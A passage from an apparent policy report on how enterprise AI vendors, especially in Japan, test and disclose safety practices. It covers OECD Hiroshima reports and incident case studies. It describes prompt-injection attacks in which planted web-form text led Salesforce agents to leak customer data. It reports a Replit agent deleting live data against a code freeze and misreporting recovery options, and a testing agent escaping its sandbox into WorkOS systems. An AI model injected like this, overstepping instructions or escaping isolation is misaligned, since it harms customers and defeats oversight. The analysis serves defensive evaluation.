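South Korea's AI Basic Act also covers firms that build products on other companies' models. If a product is "high-impact", such as one that screens job or loan applicants, the firm must have a risk management plan, arrange human oversight, and keep records of its safety measures. A conscientious firm would include tests in its plan, but the Act doesn't require a test before sale, as the EU's does. A separate duty to monitor and respond to safety incidents applies only to very large models. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which for many vendors would be less than the cost of a thorough red-teaming exercise.

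The two American laws apply to frontier developers. California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. Fines can reach $1 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for a report. If a Salesforce agent built on Claude sent 1,000 customers' payments to the wrong accounts, neither law would require Salesforce to report it. Anthropic would have to report it only if it met the legal definition of a critical incident, which is designed for far more serious harm.

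Such laws can still help vendors indirectly, because a lab that must publish its safety framework gives them more information about the model they rent. The EU's law could also benefit customers in Japan. A Japanese firm that sells its recruitment software in Germany will have to test the version it sells there, and if it sells the same version in Osaka, its Japanese customers will get a tested product too.

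## What Japanese firms disclose about their practices

Japan's government expects that firms will win customers if they publicly explain how they manage AI risk. The main place to do so is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. Several of Japan's largest enterprise AI vendors have answered it, some twice. Their answers are probably the best public evidence of what such firms do when no law requires them to test their products.

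### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The framework grew out of the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. By that December the G7 had agreed a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as reducing risks before release and sharing information about incidents. The code was voluntary, and the G7 needed a way to see whether anyone followed it. At an event recorded by the University of Tokyo (2026), an official from Japan's communications ministry said the questionnaire was meant to get companies to observe the code in practice. Companies describe what they do, and the answers are open to customers, markets and policymakers.

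The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, opened in February 2025. It had 39 questions in seven sections on finding risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incidents, marking AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. Almost all the answers were free text. One question was about how the organisation tests whether a model or system is ready to leave development, with red-teaming given as an example. Another was about whether it reports incidents publicly.

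In May 2026 the OECD replaced its earlier reporting framework with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. The new version keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions, most of which combine tick-boxes with written follow-ups. Each organisation first states whether it develops models, builds applications or deploys them, and the OECD marks which questions it recommends for each role. That should help vendors that rent their models, because they no longer have to work out which questions are meant for other roles. The OECD also added a question on whether firms with AI agents restrict what the agents can do, monitor them, log their actions and let people interrupt them.

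The OECD's *Browse Reports* page states that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publication, and that each organisation is solely responsible for what it submits. Taking part doesn't certify that a firm follows the code. A firm that lied would run some risk, since a customer or former employee could contradict it, but outsiders would find it very hard to catch an exaggeration about internal testing.

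### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026.

| Country | First round | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other EU countries | 4 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Six of the nine Japanese firms from the first round reported again: NEC, Fujitsu, NTT, Hitachi, KDDI and Rakuten. Two new firms joined them, the health technology company Ubie and Cognisant. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not yet appeared on the 2026 list. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year but cannot require them to. ABEJA's first report was only a year old, so its update was barely late, but the other two firms' reports dated from April 2025.

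Three of the nine Japanese firms from the first round did not return, a rate of loss similar to that elsewhere. Outside Japan, six of the 16 first-round organisations did not return, including Amazon and the Israeli model developer AI21 Labs. Japan's share of the total fell from 36% to 23% because most of the growth came from France.

Organisations promise to take part more readily than they report. When version 2.0 of the reporting framework opened, 57 organisations had said they would use it, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, the guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) for firms considering reporting. The OECD named Mistral AI and Capgemini among them, but six months later neither was on the list of organisations that had reported.

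### What France's ten reports suggest

Ten French firms answered a voluntary questionnaire even though they are subject to the EU's AI Act. They include the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelancing site Malt and the legal search company Jus Mundi. Binding law doesn't seem to discourage firms from voluntary reporting.

The EU AI Act may also encourage disclosure, since a firm preparing for it has to write down its risks and tests anyway and can reuse the text. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) gives some support for this, noting that organisations in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Only four of those organisations were in the EU, so the influence evidently reaches firms elsewhere.

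But the AI Act applies in all 27 member states, and the increase came from one of them. Reports from the rest of the EU fell from four to three. If the law were the main cause, Germany should have produced more than one report in 2026.

A likelier explanation is that France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and promoted the new version. Japan, which started the process during its own presidency, supplied the most reports in the first round, and Canada's number doubled after it chaired the G7 in 2025. Italy is an exception, having held the presidency in 2024 and produced no reports. Still, a government that contacts its companies directly probably has more effect on this list than the AI Act does, particularly as the Act's duties for high-risk products have yet to begin.

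The nine Japanese reports in the first round might reflect a strong culture of voluntary compliance, or they might reflect large firms' wish to support a project named after a Japanese city. The number of reports is not enough to tell which, so it helps to read what the firms wrote.

### NEC's answers on testing and incidents

NEC sells IT systems to companies and governments and trains its own language models, so it can't rely on a frontier lab's safety tests for those models. It described its own testing in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025).

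Under the heading of red-teaming, NEC wrote that developers are required or advised, depending on the security level, to run vulnerability checks or penetration tests with help from internal security teams. It did not mention testing whether a model can be made to give dangerous advice or whether an agent obeys instructions planted in a document.

NEC's answer on "independent external testing" described penetration tests by specialists outside the project, who are either in-house or from other NEC group companies. Most customers would take "external" to mean a company outside the group. NEC added that outside parties assess the security of its generative AI, but it didn't name them or report any of their findings.

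NEC named CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of a software vulnerability, as its measure of risk before shipment. CVSS is useful for deciding which server to patch first, but it doesn't measure how often an agent gives wrong answers.

Two other answers, both from NEC, are more encouraging. NEC has built a set of test data for detecting bias and uses it to inspect AI products at shipment, which evaluates the AI itself and not only the software. It also changed its policy on image-generation services because they carried a higher risk of copyright infringement than text. This is the report's only example of a specific risk leading to a specific change, although the change was to a policy and NEC did not connect it to a test.

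NEC said it customarily reports problems to each customer and fixes them. When asked about sharing incidents with the public, it answered "Not publicly shared." It had no programme to reward people who report flaws. However, it said it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. NEC may share its own incidents privately in return, but it described no such arrangement for AI.

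NEC stated plainly which tests it meant, so this does not look like token adoption of red-teaming. The glossary in the ministry's guide defines a red team as a group with permission to imitate an attacker against a company's security, and NEC answered the question correctly under that older meaning. J-AISI's guide calls for attacks on the AI product itself, and NEC's answers don't show that it carried these out in 2025.

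### Fujitsu's answers

Fujitsu sells to much the same customers and reported in the same month, but its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a different impression.

| Topic | NEC, April 2025 | Fujitsu, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Vulnerability checks, penetration tests, a bias test | A scanner that looks for weaknesses in language models, simulated attacks, fairness checks |
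| Outside expertise | Outside security assessments of generative AI | Experts "such as AISI" |
| Measure of risk | CVSS | None named in answer to that question |
| Test results | Reported to each customer | Given to customers through the contract process |
| Incidents | Reported to each customer, not to the public | Reported to authorities as necessary, with some information on its website |

Fujitsu's scanner covers more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities of generative AI, and a companion tool blocks attacks and harmful output. This is much closer to what J-AISI means by red-teaming. But Fujitsu developed both tools with Ben-Gurion University and linked to a press release about them, so its answer is also an advertisement. Fujitsu did not disclose how many of its products it had scanned, how many attacks succeeded, or whether a bad result had ever delayed a sale.

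In its answer about incidents, Fujitsu linked to its general pages on information security and product vulnerabilities. A customer could probably find a software flaw listed there, but might not find a case in which an AI product gave harmful advice.

Fujitsu says that during the contract process it explains to customers the training data, the model's measured performance, its vulnerabilities and the plan for handling errors, "according to the customer's required level". This supports the vendors' argument that enterprise customers receive test results in private. It also suggests that customers who don't know what to ask for will receive less, even though they are the least able to test the product themselves.

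### What the new form would reveal

The OECD lists second reports from NEC and Fujitsu, both dated 2 October 2026. The reporting form changed between the two rounds, which makes them harder to compare, because a firm's answer can differ even if its practices have not changed.

| Topic | NEC's answer in 2025 | What the OECD asks in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | A description of penetration tests | Boxes for internal red-teaming, third-party red-teaming and adversarial testing |
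| Acting on results | Developers and business divisions discuss countermeasures | Who decides on deployment, on what evidence and with which approvals |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | None | Which kinds of reward the firm offers |
| Incidents | "Not publicly shared" | Whether the firm shares information publicly, in confidence or with regulators, and what it shares |
| Agents | No specific question | Which controls the firm applies |

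The checkboxes make it much easier to count practices across firms, but they can hide important differences. In a footnote, the OECD defines internal red-teaming as imitating an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. NEC could tick that box for the same penetration tests it described in 2025, and OpenAI could tick it for months of attacks on a model. Free-text answers were tedious to compare, but they let readers see that NEC was describing a different practice.

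The written question about deployment decisions is the best addition. A good answer would name the person who can stop a release and the evidence that person must see, but the OECD doesn't ask for the number of tests or failures, or for an example of a delayed release.

The cybersecurity questions also have a new box for responsibilities that a vendor has delegated by contract to a model or infrastructure provider. This is a fair option for a small firm that pays to use Claude, and it is more informative than a blank. But the OECD doesn't ask the firm to name the provider or confirm that the provider does the work, so a firm could also tick the box for a task that each company believes the other is doing.

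It is still uncertain whether second reports reveal more than first ones, though Salesforce's nearly unchanged answers in the pilot were discouraging. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, which should provide a fuller comparison.

### Two readings of the first round

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and was pleased with them. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more secure, and that many were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risks.

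Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more reserved in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI community and interviewed some of those involved. They valued the framework and wanted more firms to join, but found that most answers were general and difficult to verify. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Most also did not separate existing practices from those they were planning or trying out.

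According to NEC's report, its developers are "required/recommended" to run certain tests, and a project "can undergo" a penetration test by another team. This wording doesn't make clear whether nearly all products get these tests or hardly any do.

The reports also differ in scope. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 that covered the whole company, ten that mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one that focused on models. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. A bank comparing two vendors might find a general policy in one report and details of a particular model in the other, but nothing in either about the agent it was considering buying.

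The two readings can be reconciled, because the OECD summarised the practices that organisations described, while the Brookings study also considered whether a reader could check them. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, so its conclusion about significant steps rests on what firms report. The Brookings team had no evidence that the firms were exaggerating. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The effect of these ties, if any, is more likely to have been to soften the study's criticism.

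In the study, telecoms operators and IT services firms tended to manage AI through their existing risk systems, including ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews, and wrote little about problems specific to AI. This pattern fits Japan especially well. NTT, KDDI and SoftBank were among the telecoms operators in that round, and NEC's report is similar. The approach is weak for AI agents because a security review may miss their typical failures.

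### Why firms report, and why they object to ranking

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations in 2025. Four were American and most of the others were Japanese. According to Bogen and colleagues, the interviews showed that organisations took part for different reasons, and that there was a tension between firms' wish for flexibility and the need for a standard format.

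Some of the benefits are internal. To answer the questions, a firm's managers, engineers, lawyers and front-line staff have to agree on what it does. The University of Tokyo's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)* (2026) treats this cooperation as central to the exercise. In the Japanese edition, *AIガバナンスに資する透明性レポートハンドブック（第1.0版）*, 江間, 工藤 and 実積 (2025) present their worksheets as a starting point for looking honestly at a firm's current state, and hope that AI governance will become a culture instead of a set of documents. NTT's account in that edition mentions outside recognition and greater influence for its group-wide AI policy.

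These benefits are plausible, and they don't depend on anyone outside the firm reading the report. An engineer who learns while filling in the form that nobody is responsible for switching off an agent can get that fixed the same week. But a firm can also fill in the form without learning anything. The ministry's guide lists suitable elements for each answer, such as stress tests, bias evaluations and threat modelling for the question on testing. The list helps a small firm that has never heard of threat modelling, but a firm that does none of these things could also use it to write a fairly good answer.

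The Tokyo researchers had proposed ranking or scoring the reports, and the firms objected. Self-interest may explain part of this, since a ranking would expose the firms at the bottom. But there is also a good argument for their objection, which is that scoring unverified reports would reward good writing. NEC would probably lose points for admitting that it keeps incidents private while a vaguer competitor lost none, so firms would soon learn to be vague.

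A ranking would be fairer if it used verifiable facts, such as test results that a named outside tester would confirm. More modestly, Bogen and colleagues recommend that firms disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what findings. They also suggest that governments count a meaningful report in a firm's favour when they buy AI. Without some checking, though, that would mostly encourage firms to produce more reports.

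### The firms that did not report

The Japanese firms on the OECD's list volunteered, and most are large companies with government-relations staff. NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks reported to the OECD and also joined the task force that tried out J-AISI's testing tool. NTT and SoftBank reported too, and their subsidiaries NTT DATA and SB Intuitions joined the task force. Counting both activities as evidence of wide adoption would therefore count many of the same companies twice.

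Voluntary reports can make good testing look more common than it is. Suppose Japan had 1,000 AI vendors, of which 100 tested their products well. If six of those 100 reported to the OECD, and three of the other 900 did, two-thirds of the reports would describe good testing, although only 10% of vendors tested well.

Many firms may not know enough about the framework to consider it. About half of the respondents to the Brookings survey were familiar with it, but not in detail. The researchers found them through LinkedIn, professional mailing lists and Slack channels, so respondents were probably more interested in AI governance than the staff of an ordinary software company. Bogen and colleagues also heard that small firms may lack the staff and policy knowledge to complete a report, even if they want to.

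To learn what ordinary Japanese vendors do, a ministry would have to survey a random sample of them. It should ask separately whether a firm knows the national guidelines, whether it has changed anything because of them, and whether it has tested the product it sells today. Large firms may well answer yes to the first question much more often than to the third. Asking for the date of the last test and one fault it found would make it harder for firms to claim testing they haven't done. The ministry should also publish how many firms declined to answer, because vendors that have never tested their products have a reason not to respond.

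## Enterprise deployments that tested the safeguards

When an AI product fails in use, outsiders can compare the vendor's promises with what happened. Salesforce, ServiceNow, Replit and WorkOS all faced such a comparison in 2025 or 2026. A Japanese government agency tested an AI tool before release, found serious faults and held it back.

### Salesforce's web form

Many companies have a Salesforce form on their website where potential customers leave their details. The text goes into the company's customer records, and an employee can then ask an Agentforce agent to process the new entry. Salesforce supplies the form, the agent platform and a list of trusted web addresses to which the software may send data. The company decides what its agent can read, but neither it nor Salesforce controls what strangers type into the form.

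In 2025 Salesforce told the OECD about its design reviews, penetration tests and an activity called "ExploitAI". It also describes quick "smoke tests", which may lead to deeper attacks by employees or experts before release. Salesforce's undated page *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a filter that scores users' prompts before they reach the model. Salesforce's researchers repeatedly attacked the filter and used the results to improve it. But the attacks they list, such as role-play and requests for malicious code, don't include instructions hidden in a customer record.

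In July 2025 the security firm Noma found a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, that let an attacker use text in a Salesforce web form to make an AI agent collect sensitive customer data and send it to an outsider. The data could get out because one of Salesforce's trusted web addresses had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce took back the address and began blocking agents from sending output to addresses not on its trusted list.

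About a month after the flaw became public, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer described the company's agent testing as "robust" in IT Brew's *What experts think about Agentforce’s data privacy* (2025). Researchers then extracted data through the same type of form twice more. The dates in the table come mainly from ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* and Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (2026).

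| Finder | Told Salesforce | Fix | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noma (ForcedLeak) | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| Capsule Security | Unknown | By April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Zenity Labs (SalesBleed) | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 |

Capsule showed that hidden instructions in a single form entry could make an agent email out many records. According to longform.social, Salesforce accepted that the instructions worked but called the leak "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. This defence is weak because a vendor that makes approval optional should expect some customers to leave it off, and should test the product that way.

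Zenity's attack got past the block on untrusted addresses that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak, and Salesforce then closed that gap too. Blocking the routes by which data can leave is reasonable, since a model can't reliably tell instructions from other text, and Salesforce itself presents the block as a defence for when an injection has already succeeded. But an agent that processes one enquiry probably doesn't need to read every other account, and narrower permissions would have limited the damage however the data left.

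Ordinary security checks would have caught the expired address and stopped the version of ForcedLeak that Noma demonstrated, but the agent would still have followed instructions planted by outsiders. A frontier lab could have measured how often its model follows such instructions, but it would not have known about the web form or the list of addresses. Red-teaming the finished product, with testers planting text in every field that outsiders can fill in, is the practice most likely to have caught all three leaks.

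Shared reports of similar attacks were already available but did not prevent the leaks. Zenity traces the technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make a Bing agent leak data. On 11 June 2025, 47 days before Noma contacted Salesforce, the research group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The head of Aim Labs called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak. Salesforce has some excuse for ForcedLeak, since seven weeks is a short time to check a large product, but much less for SalesBleed, because by then it had a detailed report about its own form.

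The researchers work for firms that sell AI security, so they benefit if their findings sound alarming. It is also unclear whether any criminal used these flaws. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), the entry on Capsule's findings in the OECD's incident monitor, classes them as an actual harm on the grounds that someone exploited the flaws in practice. But the entry is AI-generated and may wrongly count Capsule's demonstration as an attack. A vendor using such a database to decide what to test would still learn about the flaws, but a researcher counting real attacks could get the wrong number.

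### An impostor at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to run IT help desks and other internal services, and has added AI agents to it. It hosts the software for many customers, while others run it on their own servers. ServiceNow writes the code that checks who is making a request, and each customer decides what its users may do.

In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni reported a flaw in ServiceNow's software that let someone who had not logged in pose as another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October and sent patches to its partners and to customers who host their own systems. The company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

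The relevant stated practice was the ordinary routine for handling software vulnerabilities, and ServiceNow mostly followed it well. It credited Costello and listed the versions that contained the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, records that ServiceNow reserved a number on 28 October and published the entry on 12 January 2026, 74 days after the main fix. The delay gave customers time to install the patch before attackers could read about the flaw, but customers on hosted systems may have had no reason to check their logs for an impostor until January.

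Ordinary security testing would probably have prevented this flaw. Even an agent with perfect judgement could have obeyed the impostor, because the request would have appeared to come from someone authorized to make it. Months of red-teaming the model for dangerous answers would have missed the problem, as would an evaluation of how accurately the agent completes its tasks. But an impostor who can give orders to a capable agent may do more damage than one who has to navigate the software's menus.

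### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was testing it in a 12-day experiment. Replit controlled the agent, its tools and its database connections, while Lemkin could give it instructions. He had ordered a "code freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his live data without asking him to confirm.

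Replit's main stated safeguard was its backups. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that a user could restore a project with one click if the agent made a mistake, according to NDTV. But Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin this would not work in his case, and that he had to recover the data manually. According to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, so it could not direct a user to the right recovery method. This probably explains why it wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore his data that way.

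Lemkin described the incident publicly on the social network X, so its disclosure did not depend on the vendor. Masad replied on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Within 72 hours of the problems, he had announced a separation between development and live databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. He also offered a refund and promised a post-mortem. It is unclear whether Replit published one that other vendors could learn from.

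Replit kept its main change, the separation of development and live databases, after the publicity faded. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit made this separation standard for new apps, so developers have to move changes to the live database by hand. Replit's documentation now explains how to check changes in a preview and restore a live database to an earlier point in time.

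Software teams kept test data and live data apart long before AI agents existed, and that precaution alone would probably have saved Lemkin's database. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and models usually, but not always, follow instructions. Without permission to delete live data, the agent could not have done so even if it misread him.

A product-level evaluation would also have been useful. Testers could have told the agent to change nothing, given it a long list of tempting repairs, and counted the changes it made. They could also have asked it how to undo a deletion, which takes no expertise in AI. Its answer would probably have exposed the wrong advice about backups, a problem that separating the databases does not fix.

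### The escaped test agent at WorkOS

In October 2026, WorkOS, which sells infrastructure to software developers, lost customer records to an AI agent that belonged to a security researcher, not to WorkOS or one of its customers. The researcher was running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX, an AI framework for penetration testing. The researcher controlled the agent and its test environment, while WorkOS controlled the sales tool that held the records.

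The researcher relied on isolation as a safeguard, but according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the agent left its isolated environment and reached the sales tool. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and the agent retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries the same day, traced them to the tool and removed public access to it. It disclosed the breach on 2 November and explained the cause four days later, after the researcher had come forward.

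WorkOS disclosed the incident three days after discovering it, far better than the 83 days between Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and Anthropic's report of it. The comparison somewhat favors WorkOS, because a victim has less to be embarrassed about than the agent's owner, and Anthropic's 83 days include the time it took to discover what its model had done. The claim that the escape was accidental rests on the researcher's word. Attackers have used ARTEX deliberately against South Korean banks and other targets, so an investigator would want to see the agent's logs.

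WorkOS listed four security gaps that let the agent in. Closing them would have kept out this agent and probably a human intruder too. A practice from the frontier labs would also have helped on the researcher's side. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a researcher who runs an agent designed to break into systems could likewise disconnect the test machine.

Three months earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, which was a clear warning. But an individual researcher may have no supplier, customer or auditor who requires isolation, and the draft SAFE rules would apply only to members.

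### The child-protection tool that Japan postponed

Japan's Children and Families Agency wanted to help overworked child consultation centres decide when to take a child into temporary custody. Development of an AI tool for this began in 2021 and cost about 1 billion yen. The agency was responsible for the tool, while staff at local centres would enter the facts and make the final decision. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) reconstructs the project's history from official documents and news reports.

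The tool had been trained on about 5,000 records of abuse cases. Staff answered 91 questions on topics such as injuries and the parents' attitude, and the tool scored the need for custody and the risk of further abuse from 0 to 100. Before any release, the agency arranged a trial in which centres run by ten local governments used the tool on 100 past cases, and senior staff compared the scores with their own judgement.

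| Senior staff's opinion of the custody score | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too low | 41 |
| Too high | 13 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 |
| No doubt raised | 38 |

*Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) described the tool as incorrect in about 60% of cases. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the trial recorded experienced people's impressions and nobody knows the correct score for a past case. Still, the 41 low scores are alarming, since a low score could persuade an inexperienced worker to leave a child in danger. Staff also complained that important questions were missing and that they could record whether a child was injured but not how badly.

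After a further review with outside experts, the agency concluded that centres were unlikely to use the tool and that it could lead to wrong decisions, and it postponed the release. The agency had presented the trial results to a government committee in December 2024, and newspapers reported the story the following March. The agency now plans a tool that learns from written case notes, and it has budgeted for software that transcribes and summarises interviews and phone calls. In January 2026 it invited bids for work that includes nationwide AI tools for the centres, according to the Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026).

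This product-level evaluation worked as it should. It used real cases and the people who would rely on the product, and a bad result stopped the release. But it could have come much earlier. If 62% of scores look doubtful, there is less than a 1% chance (0.38⁵) that five randomly chosen cases all look fine. An early trial of a rough version might have saved much of the money.

The case shows that a Japanese organisation can stop an AI project without a law forcing it to, but it doesn't show that a practice spread from the frontier labs. Work on the tool started before ChatGPT existed, and the tool was a scoring system rather than a product built on a lab's model. Testing a new tool on old cases is also a much older practice than AI safety.

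Cancelling a project because of its trial results may be less common than it should be. Kishimoto and Kudo argue that Japanese officials find it very hard to cancel a project, because government is expected not to make mistakes and a cancellation can damage careers. They want agencies to decide before a trial which results would end the project. The same practice would help companies, where a product manager who has spent two years on an agent may excuse almost any result.

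### A death in Mie Prefecture

Kishimoto and Kudo also examine an earlier case in which the public blamed AI for something it probably did not cause. In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Mie Prefecture, where child consultation centres were using a different tool from the company AiCAN. The tool had reported that staff took the child into custody in 39% of similar past cases. News coverage gave the impression that officials had trusted this number and left her at home.

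The centre decided against custody in February 2022, over a year before her death, and ran the AI analysis the next day. A review committee found that the result had played almost no part in the decision, based partly on login records that gave no sign that the caseworker or any superior had looked at the analysis on the day they decided. The committee recommended making better use of AI rather than using it less.

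AiCAN said publicly that it was cooperating with the inquiry. It later disputed a detail in the committee's report, that results normally took until the next day, and said its software displayed them immediately. Both accounts could be right if the centre entered its data late.

Red-teaming the model would not have changed the decision, because staff made it without using the model. Without the login records, the case might well have been listed in an incident database as a fatal AI error. Vendors might then have worked on making the score more accurate, even though the more pressing problem was that busy staff weren't using the tool.

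### What outsiders find and what they miss

Researchers found the flaws at Salesforce and ServiceNow, and a customer found Replit's. Outsiders can also find problems that no single customer would see. In September 2026, Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). The images had become public during AI-assisted code reviews.

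But such discoveries reveal very little about how often vendors' own tests work. Suppose 100 agents each have one serious flaw. The public would hear about five flaws if vendors caught 80 before release and outsiders found five of the remaining 20, or if vendors caught only ten and outsiders found five of the remaining 90.

The sample also reflects what people look for, and security firms are good at finding leaks and break-ins. A security researcher who finds a leak can publish it under a memorable name and perhaps win customers. There is much less reward for finding that an agent misquotes fees or ranks job applicants unfairly, and proving it may take months of records. So ordinary security may not be enough for most failures of enterprise AI, even though it would have prevented or limited several of these.

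Salesforce described several kinds of testing, yet outsiders got data out through the same type of form three times. So customers cannot assume from a vendor's red-teaming claim that anyone has tested the places where strangers can insert text. To avoid their failures, the four American firms needed tighter access controls, narrower permissions or tests of the whole product, not tests for biological weapons or other catastrophic capabilities.

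Successful testing is even harder to observe. The Children and Families Agency had to explain its decision to a committee that publishes its papers. A software company that drops a feature after a bad test result usually doesn't have to explain its decision publicly, and its customers may never know the feature existed.

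## The argument that norms spread without binding rules

Japan's policy for ordinary AI vendors relies on safety practices spreading through the market without a law that requires them. For that to work, five things have to be true:

1. Vendors learn of the practices.
2. Adopting them pays, because customers or partners can see and reward it.
3. The form that vendors adopt keeps its safety function.
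4. Firms that hold back do not gain enough to pull the others down.
5. The practices spread as fast as AI capability grows.

Each of these is plausible, but the argument holds only if all five are true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five were. The real odds are probably better, since firms want to learn in a market where adoption is profitable.

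There is little direct evidence from AI on the second, third and fourth premises, but researchers have measured the results of voluntary schemes that other industries have run for decades. Three are especially useful here: the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the environmental management standard ISO 14001, and a climate plan run by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

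### Do vendors hear about the practices?

Large vendors such as NEC, Fujitsu and NTT DATA helped to try out J-AISI's testing tool, and anyone can download J-AISI's guides. Voluntary schemes can reach smaller firms too. Keidanren's plan encouraged small and medium-sized companies to set climate targets, according to earlier research cited in *Success and Failure of the Voluntary Action Plan* (Lu, Sugino and colleagues, 2021).

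But hearing about a practice is easier than learning how to do it. When asked about red-teaming, for example, NEC described penetration tests. Knowledge also tends to circulate among firms that already have some. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a study of 16 chemical facilities, which found that Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had an environmental programme. A vendor with a security team will understand a report about instructions hidden in a web form, while a five-person start-up may never read it.

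But the start-up has a contract with a model supplier or cloud provider. If these companies sent every customer a short set of product tests with each new model, nearly all vendors would at least know what to test, so the first premise is the easiest of the five to fix.

### Does adoption pay?

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 is a good example of a voluntary practice that benefits the organizations that adopt it. To get certified, a facility reviews its environmental practices, assigns responsibilities, and plans how to correct problems. Setting this up and having it audited cost $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, yet nearly 50,000 facilities were certified within about seven years of the standard's launch in 1996.

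In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) argue that firms paid for certification under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, to benefit from its reputation. Ford required its suppliers to get certified, and a Wisconsin official called it the "gold standard" of its type. One plant manager doubted that consumers recognised it, but consumer recognition matters less for enterprise AI vendors because their customers, like Ford, are businesses.

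But customers reward what they can see, which is usually the certificate. If they can't tell careful members from careless ones, a careless firm has the most to gain from joining. Responsible Care, a chemical industry safety program, seems to have had this problem. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The association required all its members to take part. King and Lenox found that large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, but so were companies that polluted more than others of their size in the same line of business.

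It can be good for the worst firms to join, since they have the most to learn. Potoski and Prakash found that facilities with middling legal records were the most likely to adopt ISO 14001, and that certification seemed to help less among those with already perfect records. So a reward for joining can improve safety, but only if the practice changes what members do.

### Does the practice still work after it spreads?

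Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which specified activities but not results. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

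King and Lenox could measure the effect because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Members improved no faster than non-members. Some tests suggested that members improved more slowly, but that result was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms.

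Over the same period, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%. The association could have truthfully advertised great progress, and only the comparison with non-members shows that Responsible Care may have had little to do with the decline. The programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

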